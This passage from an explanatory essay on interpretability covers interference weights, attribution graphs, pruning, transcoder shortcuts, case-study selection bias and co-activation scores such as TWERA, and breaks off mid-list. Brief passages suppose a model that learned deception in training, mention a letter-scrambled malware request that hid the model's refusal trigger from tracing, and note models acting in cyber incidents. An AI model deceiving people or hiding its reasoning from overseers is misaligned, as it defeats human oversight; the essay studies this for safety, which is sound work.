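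*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) names these two situations. Alternating interference happens when one feature is present and the network has to avoid detecting the other. Simultaneous interference happens when both are present and distort each other. For independent features that each occur with probability p, the frequency of alternating interference falls in proportion to p, and that of simultaneous interference in proportion to p². Toy models seem to learn arrangements that cause a lot of alternating interference but not much simultaneous interference.

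Features that never occur together can therefore overlap heavily with little harm to the model's performance, and heavy overlap produces large weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tested this with two sets of 100 features, where every input contained two features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within each set, and some were very large and negative. So it is not surprising that some of the largest weights in a language model connect unrelated features.

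### Weight superposition

In a language model, features in one layer help to compute different features in the next, which is more complicated than copying them. Olah describes what happens to the weights in this case in an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). If every feature had its own dimension, the model would have a set of ideal weights. Because both layers store their features in superposition, those weights have to be squeezed into the smaller space too. Olah calls this weight superposition.

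Anyone who then reads off the weight between two features also picks up a share of the other ideal weights:

measured weight from i to j ≈ Σ (ideal weight from k to l) × (overlap of i and k) × (overlap of j and l)

The sum runs over every pair of features k and l, and an overlap is the inner product of two directions.

For example, suppose a model has an ideal weight of 1 from a "Texas" feature to a "say Austin" feature. "Knitting" happens to overlap with "Texas" by 0.3, and "say trombone" happens to overlap with "say Austin" by 0.5. From this one useful connection, we get three useless ones:

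- "knitting" to "say Austin": 0.3
- "Texas" to "say trombone": 0.5
- "knitting" to "say trombone": 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

In a real model, a huge number of useful connections contribute to every measured weight. Some contributions are positive and some are negative, so they may cancel out or add up to a large weight. Someone who found a weight of 0.5 from "Texas" to "say trombone" might spend a long time looking for a reason that doesn't exist.

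Overlap can also be useful. The 2023 note observes that weights can interfere in ways that help. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that interference between features can help too, contrary to the note's suggestion that it is always harmful. If features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that each one's overlap with the others strengthens the right answer. This happens mainly in networks that have very few dimensions or are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. The definition of "interference weight" therefore has to depend on what the weight does, not only on whether it comes from overlap.

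### Two definitions and two training runs

Olah, Turner and Conerly looked for a definition in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained the same kind of copying network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2 per cent of the time. The table WᵀW then has 10,000 weights, of which 100 should copy a feature to its own output and 9,900 should be zero. They proposed two ways to define interference:

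- **Distance from an ideal weight.** Subtract the ideal weight from the observed weight. Whatever is left over is interference.
- **Effect on the loss.** Remove the weight and see what happens to the network's loss. If the loss rises, the weight is real. If the loss stays the same or falls, the weight is interference.

Defining interference by a weight's distance from its ideal value can give a different answer than defining it by the weight's effect on the loss. Suppose a weight should ideally be 1 but is 0.7 after training. It contains −0.3 of interference by the distance definition, but by the loss definition it is a real weight, because removing it would increase the loss. If the network never learned a connection that it ideally would have, the distance definition counts the gap as interference, even though there is nothing to remove.

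The distance definition also requires a way to find the ideal weights of a model that nobody designed. One idea is to give every feature its own dimension and continue training, to remove the interference and leave the ideal weights. Olah and colleagues warn that this is a simplification. Dictionary features are often not perfectly clean, so a few interference weights would help slightly and survive the training. The enlarged model might also use the extra dimensions to learn connections that the original never had.

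They then trained a second copying network with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the sampled training data, and compared each weight across the two networks. The 100 real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. This makes sense because both networks are trained on the same task, which fixes the real weights, while the interference depends on how the feature directions happened to be arranged. Olah and colleagues had stopped training early because the results then looked more like those from real models. When they trained the networks fully, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still did not.

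A similar pattern in a real language model, the one-layer transformer that researchers split into features in 2023, motivated these toy networks. One of its features responds to Hebrew text. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on each possible next token is close to linear, so the Hebrew feature has a fixed weight to every token in the vocabulary. On a chart of these weights, most tokens form a large hump around zero, and Hebrew characters form a small separate hump far to the right. The chart for the toy network has much the same shape. The researchers also compared matching features in two copies of the language model trained from different seeds. As in the toy networks, the tokens that fitted a feature's meaning had high weights in both copies, while the weights in the large hump were mostly unrelated between the copies.

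The resemblance is good evidence but not proof. In the toy network, Olah and colleagues knew which weights were real because they measured each one's effect on the loss. For the Hebrew feature, they only knew which tokens were Hebrew, so an odd-looking weight might still do something useful that nobody has thought of. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) later measured the effect of weights on the loss directly in another one-layer transformer.

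### Why size does not separate them

If all features behaved like the Hebrew one, interference would be a minor problem, because a researcher could set a threshold between the two humps and ignore everything below it.

The same 2023 model has a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as long strings of letters and digits. This feature's weights have no such gap, and run continuously from tokens that have nothing to do with base64 to tokens that hardly ever appear anywhere else. Unlike Hebrew tokens, which are set apart by their script, almost any short run of letters could turn up in a base64 string. The token "fr" appears in base64 but is also a common abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the model to give it only a modest boost. The weight behind that boost is real, but it falls among the interference weights and can't be identified as real by its size.

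The first toy network can't reproduce this because all of its real weights have the same ideal value. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second one with a harder job, computing

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a fixed random table of weights and v is −0.1 for every feature. There are 128 features in eight blocks of 16. Features only affect others in their own block, and only a tenth of the possible weights within a block are non-zero, with random values between 0 and 1. The network has to do all this through 16 dimensions, using one matrix to squeeze the features in and a different one to get them out.

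Only about 200 of the 16,384 weights between features are supposed to exist. The ideal values of these real weights can be anything from 0 to 1, so the weaker ones end up the same size as the interference weights, and the charts show the two groups overlapping heavily. A cut-off high enough to remove most of the interference would also remove real weights, while a lower one would let in too much interference, because there are about 80 interference weights for every real one. Even if only 2 per cent of the interference weights passed the cut-off, that would be more than 300, which is more than all the real weights.

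Olah and colleagues needed some effort to find a toy network that behaved like this. They wanted the two kinds of weight to overlap and two training runs to differ in a realistic way, and they achieved both only in networks that were still improving when training ended. So the second toy network shows that size can fail as a test, and the base64 feature suggests that it does fail in practice, but neither shows how often.

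### What it would cost to apply the definitions

Neither definition relies on a weight's size, so both could in principle be applied to every weight in a large model, but there are too many pairs of features for this to be practical. The loss definition requires removing each weight in turn and measuring the loss again. At a million weights per second, a computer would need 14 years to test the 450 trillion pairs in the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary.

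It couldn't go nearly that fast, because each test needs a lot of text. An average feature in that dictionary is active on about one token in 128,000, so two unrelated features with that frequency would be active on the same token about once in 16 billion tokens. Finding a single example of the weight in use would therefore take roughly as much text as Ameisen and colleagues used to train the whole dictionary.

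The distance definition avoids the separate tests, but training the ideal weights would require holding the whole 900-terabyte table in memory and adjusting it on a large amount of text. Olah and colleagues also worry that dictionaries will eventually need billions of features. A dictionary with one billion features would have more than a thousand times as many pairs as the Haiku dictionary.

They think it should still be possible to test a small sample of weights in a large model and use the results to check methods that need less compute. As a first step, they tried several such methods on toy networks, counting a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The methods scored weights by their size, by how often they have any effect, and by two measures called ERA and TWERA, which account for which features are active together. The scores looked much better when the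 researchers added up how much the recovered weights reduced the loss than when they counted the real weights recovered. Adding up the reductions seems the right way to judge a score, since missing one important weight is worse than missing a hundred trivial ones.

### Whether interference can be ignored

Even if someone found an efficient way to identify interference weights, it isn't obvious that they could safely discard them. The original model runs with all its weights, including the useless ones, so a description that leaves some out describes a slightly different model.

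One possible danger is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. In a copying network without superposition, only feature 1 affects the output for feature 1. In the pentagon, an attacker can change all five features a little, in proportion to the weights (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), and the effects add up. Ignoring the ReLU, this moves the output about 1.6 times as far as an equally large change to feature 1 alone. The squared error is 2.5 times as large, which equals the number of features per dimension.

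Elhage and colleagues tested this on their toy models, with attacks limited to a tenth of the average size of an input. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training a model to resist attacks also reduced its superposition, but removing it completely required training with attacks 80 per cent as large as the input. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of this applies to real networks, because adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites papers from 2025 and 2026 in support of the link between superposition and vulnerability.

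Olah and colleagues accept that interference may help cause adversarial examples, but they think it probably matters much less for alignment, which means making sure that an AI system has the goals its developers intended. For alignment, they mainly want to understand the real weights. They say that this view "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are not fully convinced of it. They suggest that the prospects for global analysis may depend on whether it is right.

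If a model learned in training to deceive people because deception lowered its loss, then the weights that produce the deception are helpful by the loss definition, and an analysis of the real weights should include them. An elaborate strategy seems unlikely to arise from accidental overlaps that training did nothing to encourage.

But the loss definition only measures what a weight does on a particular collection of text. A weight with no effect there counts as interference, even if it would have a large effect on some unusual prompt, such as one an attacker designed. Someone who wants to show that a model *never* does something can't leave out connections just because they do nothing on ordinary text.

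Interference may also build up across layers, which these toy networks can't show because they have only one bottleneck. *Circuits in Superposition 2* analyses networks built by hand to run many small circuits over several layers, and finds that most of the error comes from active circuits leaking into circuits that should be idle. The leak then returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer, so the largest errors don't appear until layer 2.

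## Explaining one prompt at a time, and how the prompts are chosen

Researchers can avoid most interference weights by explaining one prompt at a time. A virtual weight affects the model's computation on a prompt only if its source feature is active, and nearly all features are inactive on any one prompt. The remaining connections make up an attribution graph, which is small enough for a person to study. But we can draw conclusions about the model in general from a set of these graphs only if we know how the prompts were chosen.

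### Building an attribution graph

Anthropic uses a procedure from Ameisen and colleagues. They first run the original model on the prompt, note which CLT features are active, and freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream.

Then they replace the MLPs with the CLT. To correct the CLT's mistakes, they subtract its estimate from the MLP's output at each layer and position, and add the difference back to the estimate as a constant, called an error term. If an MLP outputs (3, 1) and the CLT estimates (2.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2).

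The result is a "local replacement model", whose output on this prompt matches the original model's exactly. The match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the CLT produced random numbers. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. A different prompt has different error terms and attention patterns, so it needs a new local replacement model.

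Each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions. These are the edges of the graph, and its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidates for the next token. For a source feature s and a target t,

edge = (activation of s) × (total strength of all direct paths from s to t)

The paths include the residual stream and every route through the frozen attention heads. A single backward pass from the target, much like those used in training, gives all the edges into it without listing the paths one by one, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

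With the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary, a ten-token prompt would have about 2,350 active features, and so at most 2.8 million pairs, compared with 450 trillion in the whole dictionary. Some interference remains, because an accidental weight between two unrelated features still appears as an edge when both are active. Including that edge is correct for a local explanation, since the weight did affect the replacement model's computation on that prompt.

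The graph leaves out inactive features, but a feature can matter because it is off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, so the graph is missing part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about unknown ones, such as the invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only when a researcher thinks of the right comparison.

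Millions of edges are still far too many to read, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths between them. If A is the table of scaled edges, the table of influences is

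B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers paths of one step, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose the output gets 60 per cent of its input from feature F and 40 per cent from an error term, and F gets 70 per cent of its input from feature G and 30 per cent from another error term. G's influence on the output is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, and then the edges that carry about 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. They chose both thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable while keeping the important paths.

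### The graph of an acronym

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers simplify them further by grouping similar features into supernodes. For example, the 18-layer research model completes the "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one because they feed the same later features, and only the fact that the word starts with D matters on this prompt.

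After grouping, the graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and these promote features for saying "DAG". Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym and to acronyms that start with N, also push the model towards that answer. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so they used their own judgement to decide which features went in each box of their diagrams.

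The researchers test a graph by setting the features in one group to the negative of their usual values in the original model, then measuring the effect on the other groups and on the answer. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA". Suppressing the group for saying "A" as the second letter hardly changed the answer until they intervened five times as strongly. That group contains one feature, while the matching group for "D" contains six.

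These tests are weaker than they look. Suppose a graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token. Suppressing A changes what A writes to the stream, and B reads the stream through a fixed encoder with the attention patterns frozen, so B will almost certainly fall. Checking whether C and the token also change is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues point this out, and Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Lindsey and colleagues also settled on their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not fit them to the results. However, the researchers typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change an answer.

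A graph also predicts what an intervention should not affect. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from Jordan to basketball and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the features on either path greatly reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the features on the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

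### How much of the computation a graph captures

The error terms let us measure how incomplete a graph is. An error term has no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there unexplained. In the example with features F and G, suppose G gets all its input from the prompt's tokens. Then 42 per cent of the influence on the output runs from the tokens through features, and the other 58 per cent starts in error terms. Ameisen and colleagues call the explained share the replacement score. They also use a more lenient measure, completeness, which is the average fraction of a node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with influential nodes weighted more heavily.

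For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the paper reports a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, and uses a graph for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone" as an illustration. The replacement score means that nearly two-fifths of the influence starts in error terms. Ordinary transcoders with the same number of features score 0.37 for replacement and 0.78 for completeness.

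The two kinds of transcoder are close on completeness but far apart on the replacement score, probably because their paths differ in length. Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from token to output has 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. If 80 per cent of the influence survives each step with the CLT and 78 per cent with ordinary transcoders, the fractions left after an average path are about 0.60 and 0.40. These are close to the reported replacement scores, so most of the CLT's advantage seems to come from its shorter paths.

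All these figures are for graphs before pruning. Afterwards the removed nodes count as errors too. Ameisen and colleagues show the cost on another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Default pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold, which is a good trade-off for finding the main paths. But the diagrams in the case studies show only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". So there is no measure of how much of the model's behavior the published diagrams explain.

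The method fails completely on some prompts. In one, a user scrambles the letters of a request for malware that searches for passwords, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error term, so nobody can trace what triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt is unlike the text they used to train the CLT. This is a problem for safety work, which has to deal with strange prompts more than most research does.

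### Whether the graph matches the original model

A graph could have no error terms and still describe the wrong computation. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect, ignoring sign, was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly by size. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct effects, which the experiment would almost certainly confirm. Still, few features had a large influence in the graph and no effect in the model, or the reverse.

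In a harsher test, the researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original, and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on the direction of the response and much worse on its size, even though they reconstruct the MLPs' outputs more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come from freezing the rescaling, in which case larger dictionaries won't fix them.

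This can be true even though interventions in the case studies mostly did what the graphs predicted, because those experiments suppress whole groups of features, often strongly, and check only whether other groups go up or down. A graph also makes much finer predictions about how much any feature at any layer affects any other. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at "a very coarse level", which seems about right.

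### How training can reward skipped steps

There is a further reason to doubt the graphs, which has to do with how CLTs are trained. Training charges a price for every active feature, and with a as the feature's activation the price is

λ × tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

where λ and c are constants and ‖d‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Joining vectors makes writing to extra layers cheap. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer has ‖d‖ = 1. If it writes another vector of length 1 to a second layer, ‖d‖ rises only to √2, or about 1.4. A separate feature for the second layer would double the price.

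For example, a network could take four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and compute whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. Its first MLP compares each pair, and its second MLP combines the results. When both pairs differ, a CLT that follows the same steps needs three active features: one for each comparison, and one in the next layer for the conclusion. If each feature writes a vector of length 1, the sum of ‖d‖ × a (decoder norm times activation) over the three features is 3.

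There are only 16 possible inputs, though, so a CLT could instead have a first-layer feature for each one. Each feature writes the results of the comparisons to the first MLP's output and the conclusion directly to the second's. If these three vectors are at right angles, the total sparsity penalty is √3, or about 1.7. When only one pair differs, or neither does, the two designs have the same penalty. Both reproduce the network perfectly, so training favors the lookup table for its lower overall penalty. A graph made from the lookup table has no second step, even though the original network can't answer without its second MLP.

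No dictionary can have a feature for every possible text, so a CLT for a language model can't be entirely a lookup table. But its millions of features could include many shortcuts of this kind. Nobody knows how common they are, because the true circuits of a large model are unknown. We would expect the CLT's shorter paths if it merges repeated features as intended, but also if it skips real steps.

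If a step appears in a CLT graph and interventions in the original model support it, as with the Texas step between "Dallas" and "Austin", that is good evidence that the model takes the step. The absence of a step is only weak evidence, so a CLT graph that goes directly from the question to the answer doesn't reliably show that the model remembered the answer instead of working it out.

### How the researchers picked their prompts

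Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 randomly chosen snippets of text, leaving out trivial ones. For the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues selected behaviors that interested them, made graphs, and wrote up the ones they learned something from. They estimate that the method gives "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is difficult to quantify. They call their examples success cases and "a biased sample". For example, the sample mostly lacks prompts where the interesting computation happens in attention.

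In one of the best-known cases, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. When they suppressed these features at the line break and added one for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed. The same intervention on any other token had no effect.

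This shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme in advance, and one case is enough to refute the claim that a model trained to predict the next word can never look further ahead. But one case doesn't establish how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they suggest that the model may not always plan, or that it may plan using features their CLT doesn't have.

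The same uncertainty affects any attempt to use this method to estimate how often a model uses a mechanism. Suppose researchers could interpret a quarter of the graphs and found the mechanism in all of those. The model could be using it on anywhere from a quarter of the prompts to all of them. We can't assume that the remaining prompts resemble the others, because whatever made their graphs hard to read may also mean that the model handles them differently. Adding more hand-picked cases wouldn't narrow the range.

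### A model where someone mapped every feature in a layer

Geneformer, a transformer that processes data about single cells, with genes in place of words, offers a rare chance to see what a selective study leaves out. An earlier study traced 30 of its features per layer, chosen from those that best matched known biology. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, then traced all 4,065 SAE features in layer 5 that were active often enough to study. Kendiukhov set these features to zero one at a time, measured the change in features at three later layers across 20 cells, and kept the connections with a large and consistent effect.

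The full map has 1,393,850 connections, about 27 times as many as the 52,116 in the selective one. This ratio is hard to interpret because the selective study used 200 cells per feature and looked at 12 later layers. Its features averaged 1,737 connections, or about 145 per later layer, compared with about 114 in the full map. By this rough measure, the selected features were only slightly better connected than the rest.

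The selective map is a poor guide to the most important parts of the layer because the study missed some of the best-connected features. Only 72 features, or 1.8 per cent, have more than 1,000 connections. Of the 20 best-connected features, 8 match nothing in the standard databases of biological pathways, so a rule that requires a match would have excluded them. Features without a match make up 46 per cent of the whole layer and 40 per cent of the top 20, which suggests that a recognisable label is a very weak indicator of a feature's importance.

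Researchers who study language models are open to the same bias, since the features that are easiest to label and the prompts that make the clearest stories are the most likely to end up in a paper. We can't infer from Geneformer how large the bias is in a language model. Geneformer is also much easier to map. Kendiukhov's experiment took 17.7 hours, or about 16 seconds per feature. At that speed, the 30 million features in the Haiku dictionary would take 15 years, before allowing for the much greater computation a larger model needs.

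A complete list of connections also contains less information than its length suggests. When Kendiukhov removed three related features together, the effect was about 59% of the sum of their separate effects. Many of the 1.4 million connections must therefore overlap, with several features having similar effects.

### The defence of case studies, and Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey and colleagues defend case studies by comparing their tools to a microscope. Biologists described cells long before they had good theories about them, and the microscope was valuable because of what people discovered with it. Interpretability researchers don't yet agree on the right units or concepts, so careful description may be the best way to find them. The poem supports this argument because the result contradicted what the researchers expected. Failures can also be useful. Freezing attention hid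 the interesting step in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, which showed what a better method would have to explain.

This is a good defence of case studies as a way to find mechanisms and improve tools, but it doesn't make the sample representative, and Lindsey and colleagues don't claim that it does. Ameisen and colleagues still describe the "North Star" of circuit research as a set of interpretable units with interpretable connections that hold globally, and say that their own graphs fall short of it.

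By the end of 2026, Anthropic's team had moved away from that goal. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the preceding year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

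Much of the argument is about urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only a model's outputs may miss more of what it is doing. There have also been incidents, including cyber exploits directed at real people and systems, and Lindsey wants to be able to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. That is a local question, and an explanation of the single incident can answer it even if the explanation doesn't hold for other inputs. Methods that work one prompt at a time therefore still have plenty of use after the change of priorities.

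A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly.

Not everyone has become more pessimistic about the original goal. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, argues that researchers were wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata blames the tangled neurons in a famous early image model on its architecture and weak tools rather than on superposition. If most neurons in language models are readable as they are, researchers could study the original network without a CLT and the error terms and skipped steps that come with it.

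Unlike the attribution-graph case studies, Cammarata's study of GPT-2 XL used a random sample. Cammarata examined 500 neurons and judged that about 70 per cent have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 4 percentage points, not counting mistakes in the judgements. In 2023, Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent main meaning could also contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with others.

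## Filtering weights by which features are active together

Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to filter out interference weights while keeping the global view. The first is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic that reflects how strongly its two features are active together on a large sample of text. The second is to restrict the table of weights to features that are active in one narrow domain, such as addition.

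### Scoring weights by co-activation

Let V be the virtual weight from a source feature i to a target feature j, and let aᵢ and aⱼ be their activations on a token. The simpler score is the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

ERA = E[1(aⱼ > 0) × aᵢ] × V

E is the average over every token in the sample, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 when it isn't. The product aᵢ × V is the source's direct contribution to the target's input. ERA averages that contribution over the sample, counting it as zero on tokens where the target is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to averaging the attribution graphs of many tokens, except that ERA leaves out contributions that pass through attention.

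ERA counts a token on which the target is barely active as much as one on which it is strongly active. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that weights each token by the target's activation. They call it the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = (E[aⱼ × aᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) × V

ERA and TWERA can rank the same features differently. Suppose a target is active at strength 10 on one token, where a chess feature is also active, and at strength 0.1 on ten other tokens, where a weather feature is active. Both sources have an activation of 1 and a weight of 1. ERA gives the weather feature ten times the score of the chess feature, because it is active with the target on ten times as many tokens. TWERA gives the chess feature 10/11, or 0.91, and the weather feature 1/11, or 0.09.

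For an example of how TWERA treats large and small weights, take a sample of 1,000 tokens in which a target is active on ten, always at strength 1. Its average activation is 0.01. Three sources have weights to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | Active alongside the target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | on 1 of the 10 tokens, at strength 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.05 | on all 10 tokens, at strength 8 | 0.4 |
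| C | 3.0 | never | 0 |

For source A, the average of aⱼ × aᵢ is 1/1,000. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.1, and multiplying by the weight of 2.0 gives 0.2. For source B, the average is 80/1,000. Dividing by 0.01 gives 8, and multiplying by the weight of 0.05 gives 0.4.

TWERA removes source C, which has the largest weight of the three but never affected anything in the sample. A researcher who sorted by weight would have looked at it first. In the 18-layer research model, TWERA removes nearly all pairs of features. An average token has 88 active features, which form about 3,800 pairs, so 150 million tokens can contain at most about 570 billion different pairs. The 10-million-feature dictionary has about 50 trillion, so roughly 99 per cent of them must get a score of zero. Gathering these statistics only requires running the model on text, without removing any weights.

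Source B's weight is a fortieth of source A's, yet its score is twice as high, purely because it is active more often and more strongly. The score of 0.4 is correct as an average contribution to the target's input. The flaw is that a weight of 0.05 could easily be an accidental overlap, and a source that is always strongly active will get a high score even from a weight that small. The formula also doesn't require source B to have a special link to the target. If source B were active at strength 8 on all 1,000 tokens, its TWERA would still be 0.4, although it would then be a constant input that gave no information about the text.

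In practice, Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. They concluded that the score relies heavily on co-activation statistics, and that it changes which connections look important as well as removing the large interference weights.

### The "say a game name" feature

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes saying the name of a game. When they sorted its connections by virtual weight, many of the strongest were to features that they couldn't interpret or that had no clear link to games. Two connections made obvious sense, one to another "say a game name" feature and one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. When they sorted by TWERA instead, those two were still near the top, many unrelated features were gone, and many more of the remaining connections were interpretable.

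This result is encouraging, but it covers only one feature, and people judged the improvement by eye. The list would likely look better whatever the weights were, because features active on the same tokens tend to concern the same subjects. A list sorted by co-activation alone would probably be full of games and sports too. Comparing the TWERA ranking with that list would show how much the weights add. The two sensible connections already near the top of the raw list are better evidence that the weights carry real information, since co-activation played no part in their ranking.

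### Dependence on the dataset

Researchers wanted to read the weights because a virtual weight is the same for every text, but TWERA depends on the text used to compute it. If source A were active on six of the target's ten tokens in another collection of text, its score would rise from 0.2 to 1.2, three times source B's, even though the model had not changed. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that TWERA often diverges far from the raw weights, which they argue makes it sensitive to the distribution of the dataset used to compute it. They prefer to work from the weights alone.

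A TWERA score therefore describes a connection's average effect over a particular collection of text. This is still more general than an attribution graph, and it may be enough to learn what a feature usually does. The score is much less useful for ruling something out because, like the loss definition of interference, it misses connections that matter only on text outside the sample.

### Why co-activation misses inhibition

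Statistics on which features are active together can also miss suppression, and collecting them from more text would not fix this. They capture the effect of a positive weight because the source and target are active at the same time. But a negative weight acts by switching the target off, so the more reliably one feature suppresses another, the less often the two are active together.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for known people and known answers suppress them. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a "can't answer" feature gets an input of 5 on every question, and a "known person" feature is active at strength 4 on half of them.

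- If the weight between them is −1, the "can't answer" feature falls from 5 to 1 on questions about known people. The average product of the two activations is 2, the target's average activation is 3, and TWERA is −0.67.
- If the weight is −2, the input on those questions is 5 − 8 = −3, so the feature is off. The two are never active together, and TWERA is 0.

The weight that suppresses the target completely gets no score, while the weaker one gets a substantial score. ERA has the same problem. In the real model, Lindsey and colleagues found that some "can't answer" features were weaker but still active on the question about Michael Jordan, while others were off. Co-activation could record the inhibition of the first group but not the second.

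This inhibition affects the model's behavior. When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features for a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". The circuit they describe is only part of the explanation, because they needed strong interventions and switching on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Still, a global map that left out the inhibition would show why the model declines to answer but not why it answers.

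Keeping every large negative weight regardless of co-activation wouldn't work either. In the 150-million-token sample, large negative weights often joined features that were never active together. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a strong enough negative weight guarantees this, even without interference. But harmless overlap can also produce such weights, as it did in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues. Co-activation statistics therefore can't show whether a large negative weight between two features that are never active together is an important inhibitory connection or an accident.

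To tell the two apart, we have to check whether the target would have been active without the weight. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this for some weights with a score called effectiveness, its successor to ERA and TWERA, which measures how much a weight changes the model's output.

### Ten thousand addition problems

The second remedy avoids these statistics by choosing a domain small enough to test in full. Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. The 18-layer model gets 98.6 per cent of them right, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gets them all right.

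For each feature, the researchers drew a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with one of the prompt's two numbers along each side and each cell showing how active the feature is at the equals sign. A stripe across the grid means the feature responds to one of the two numbers. A diagonal line means it responds to their sum, and a regular pattern of dots means it responds to their final digits. The grid shows every case in which the feature is active on these prompts, so researchers don't have to guess from examples.

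The grids show three main kinds of feature:

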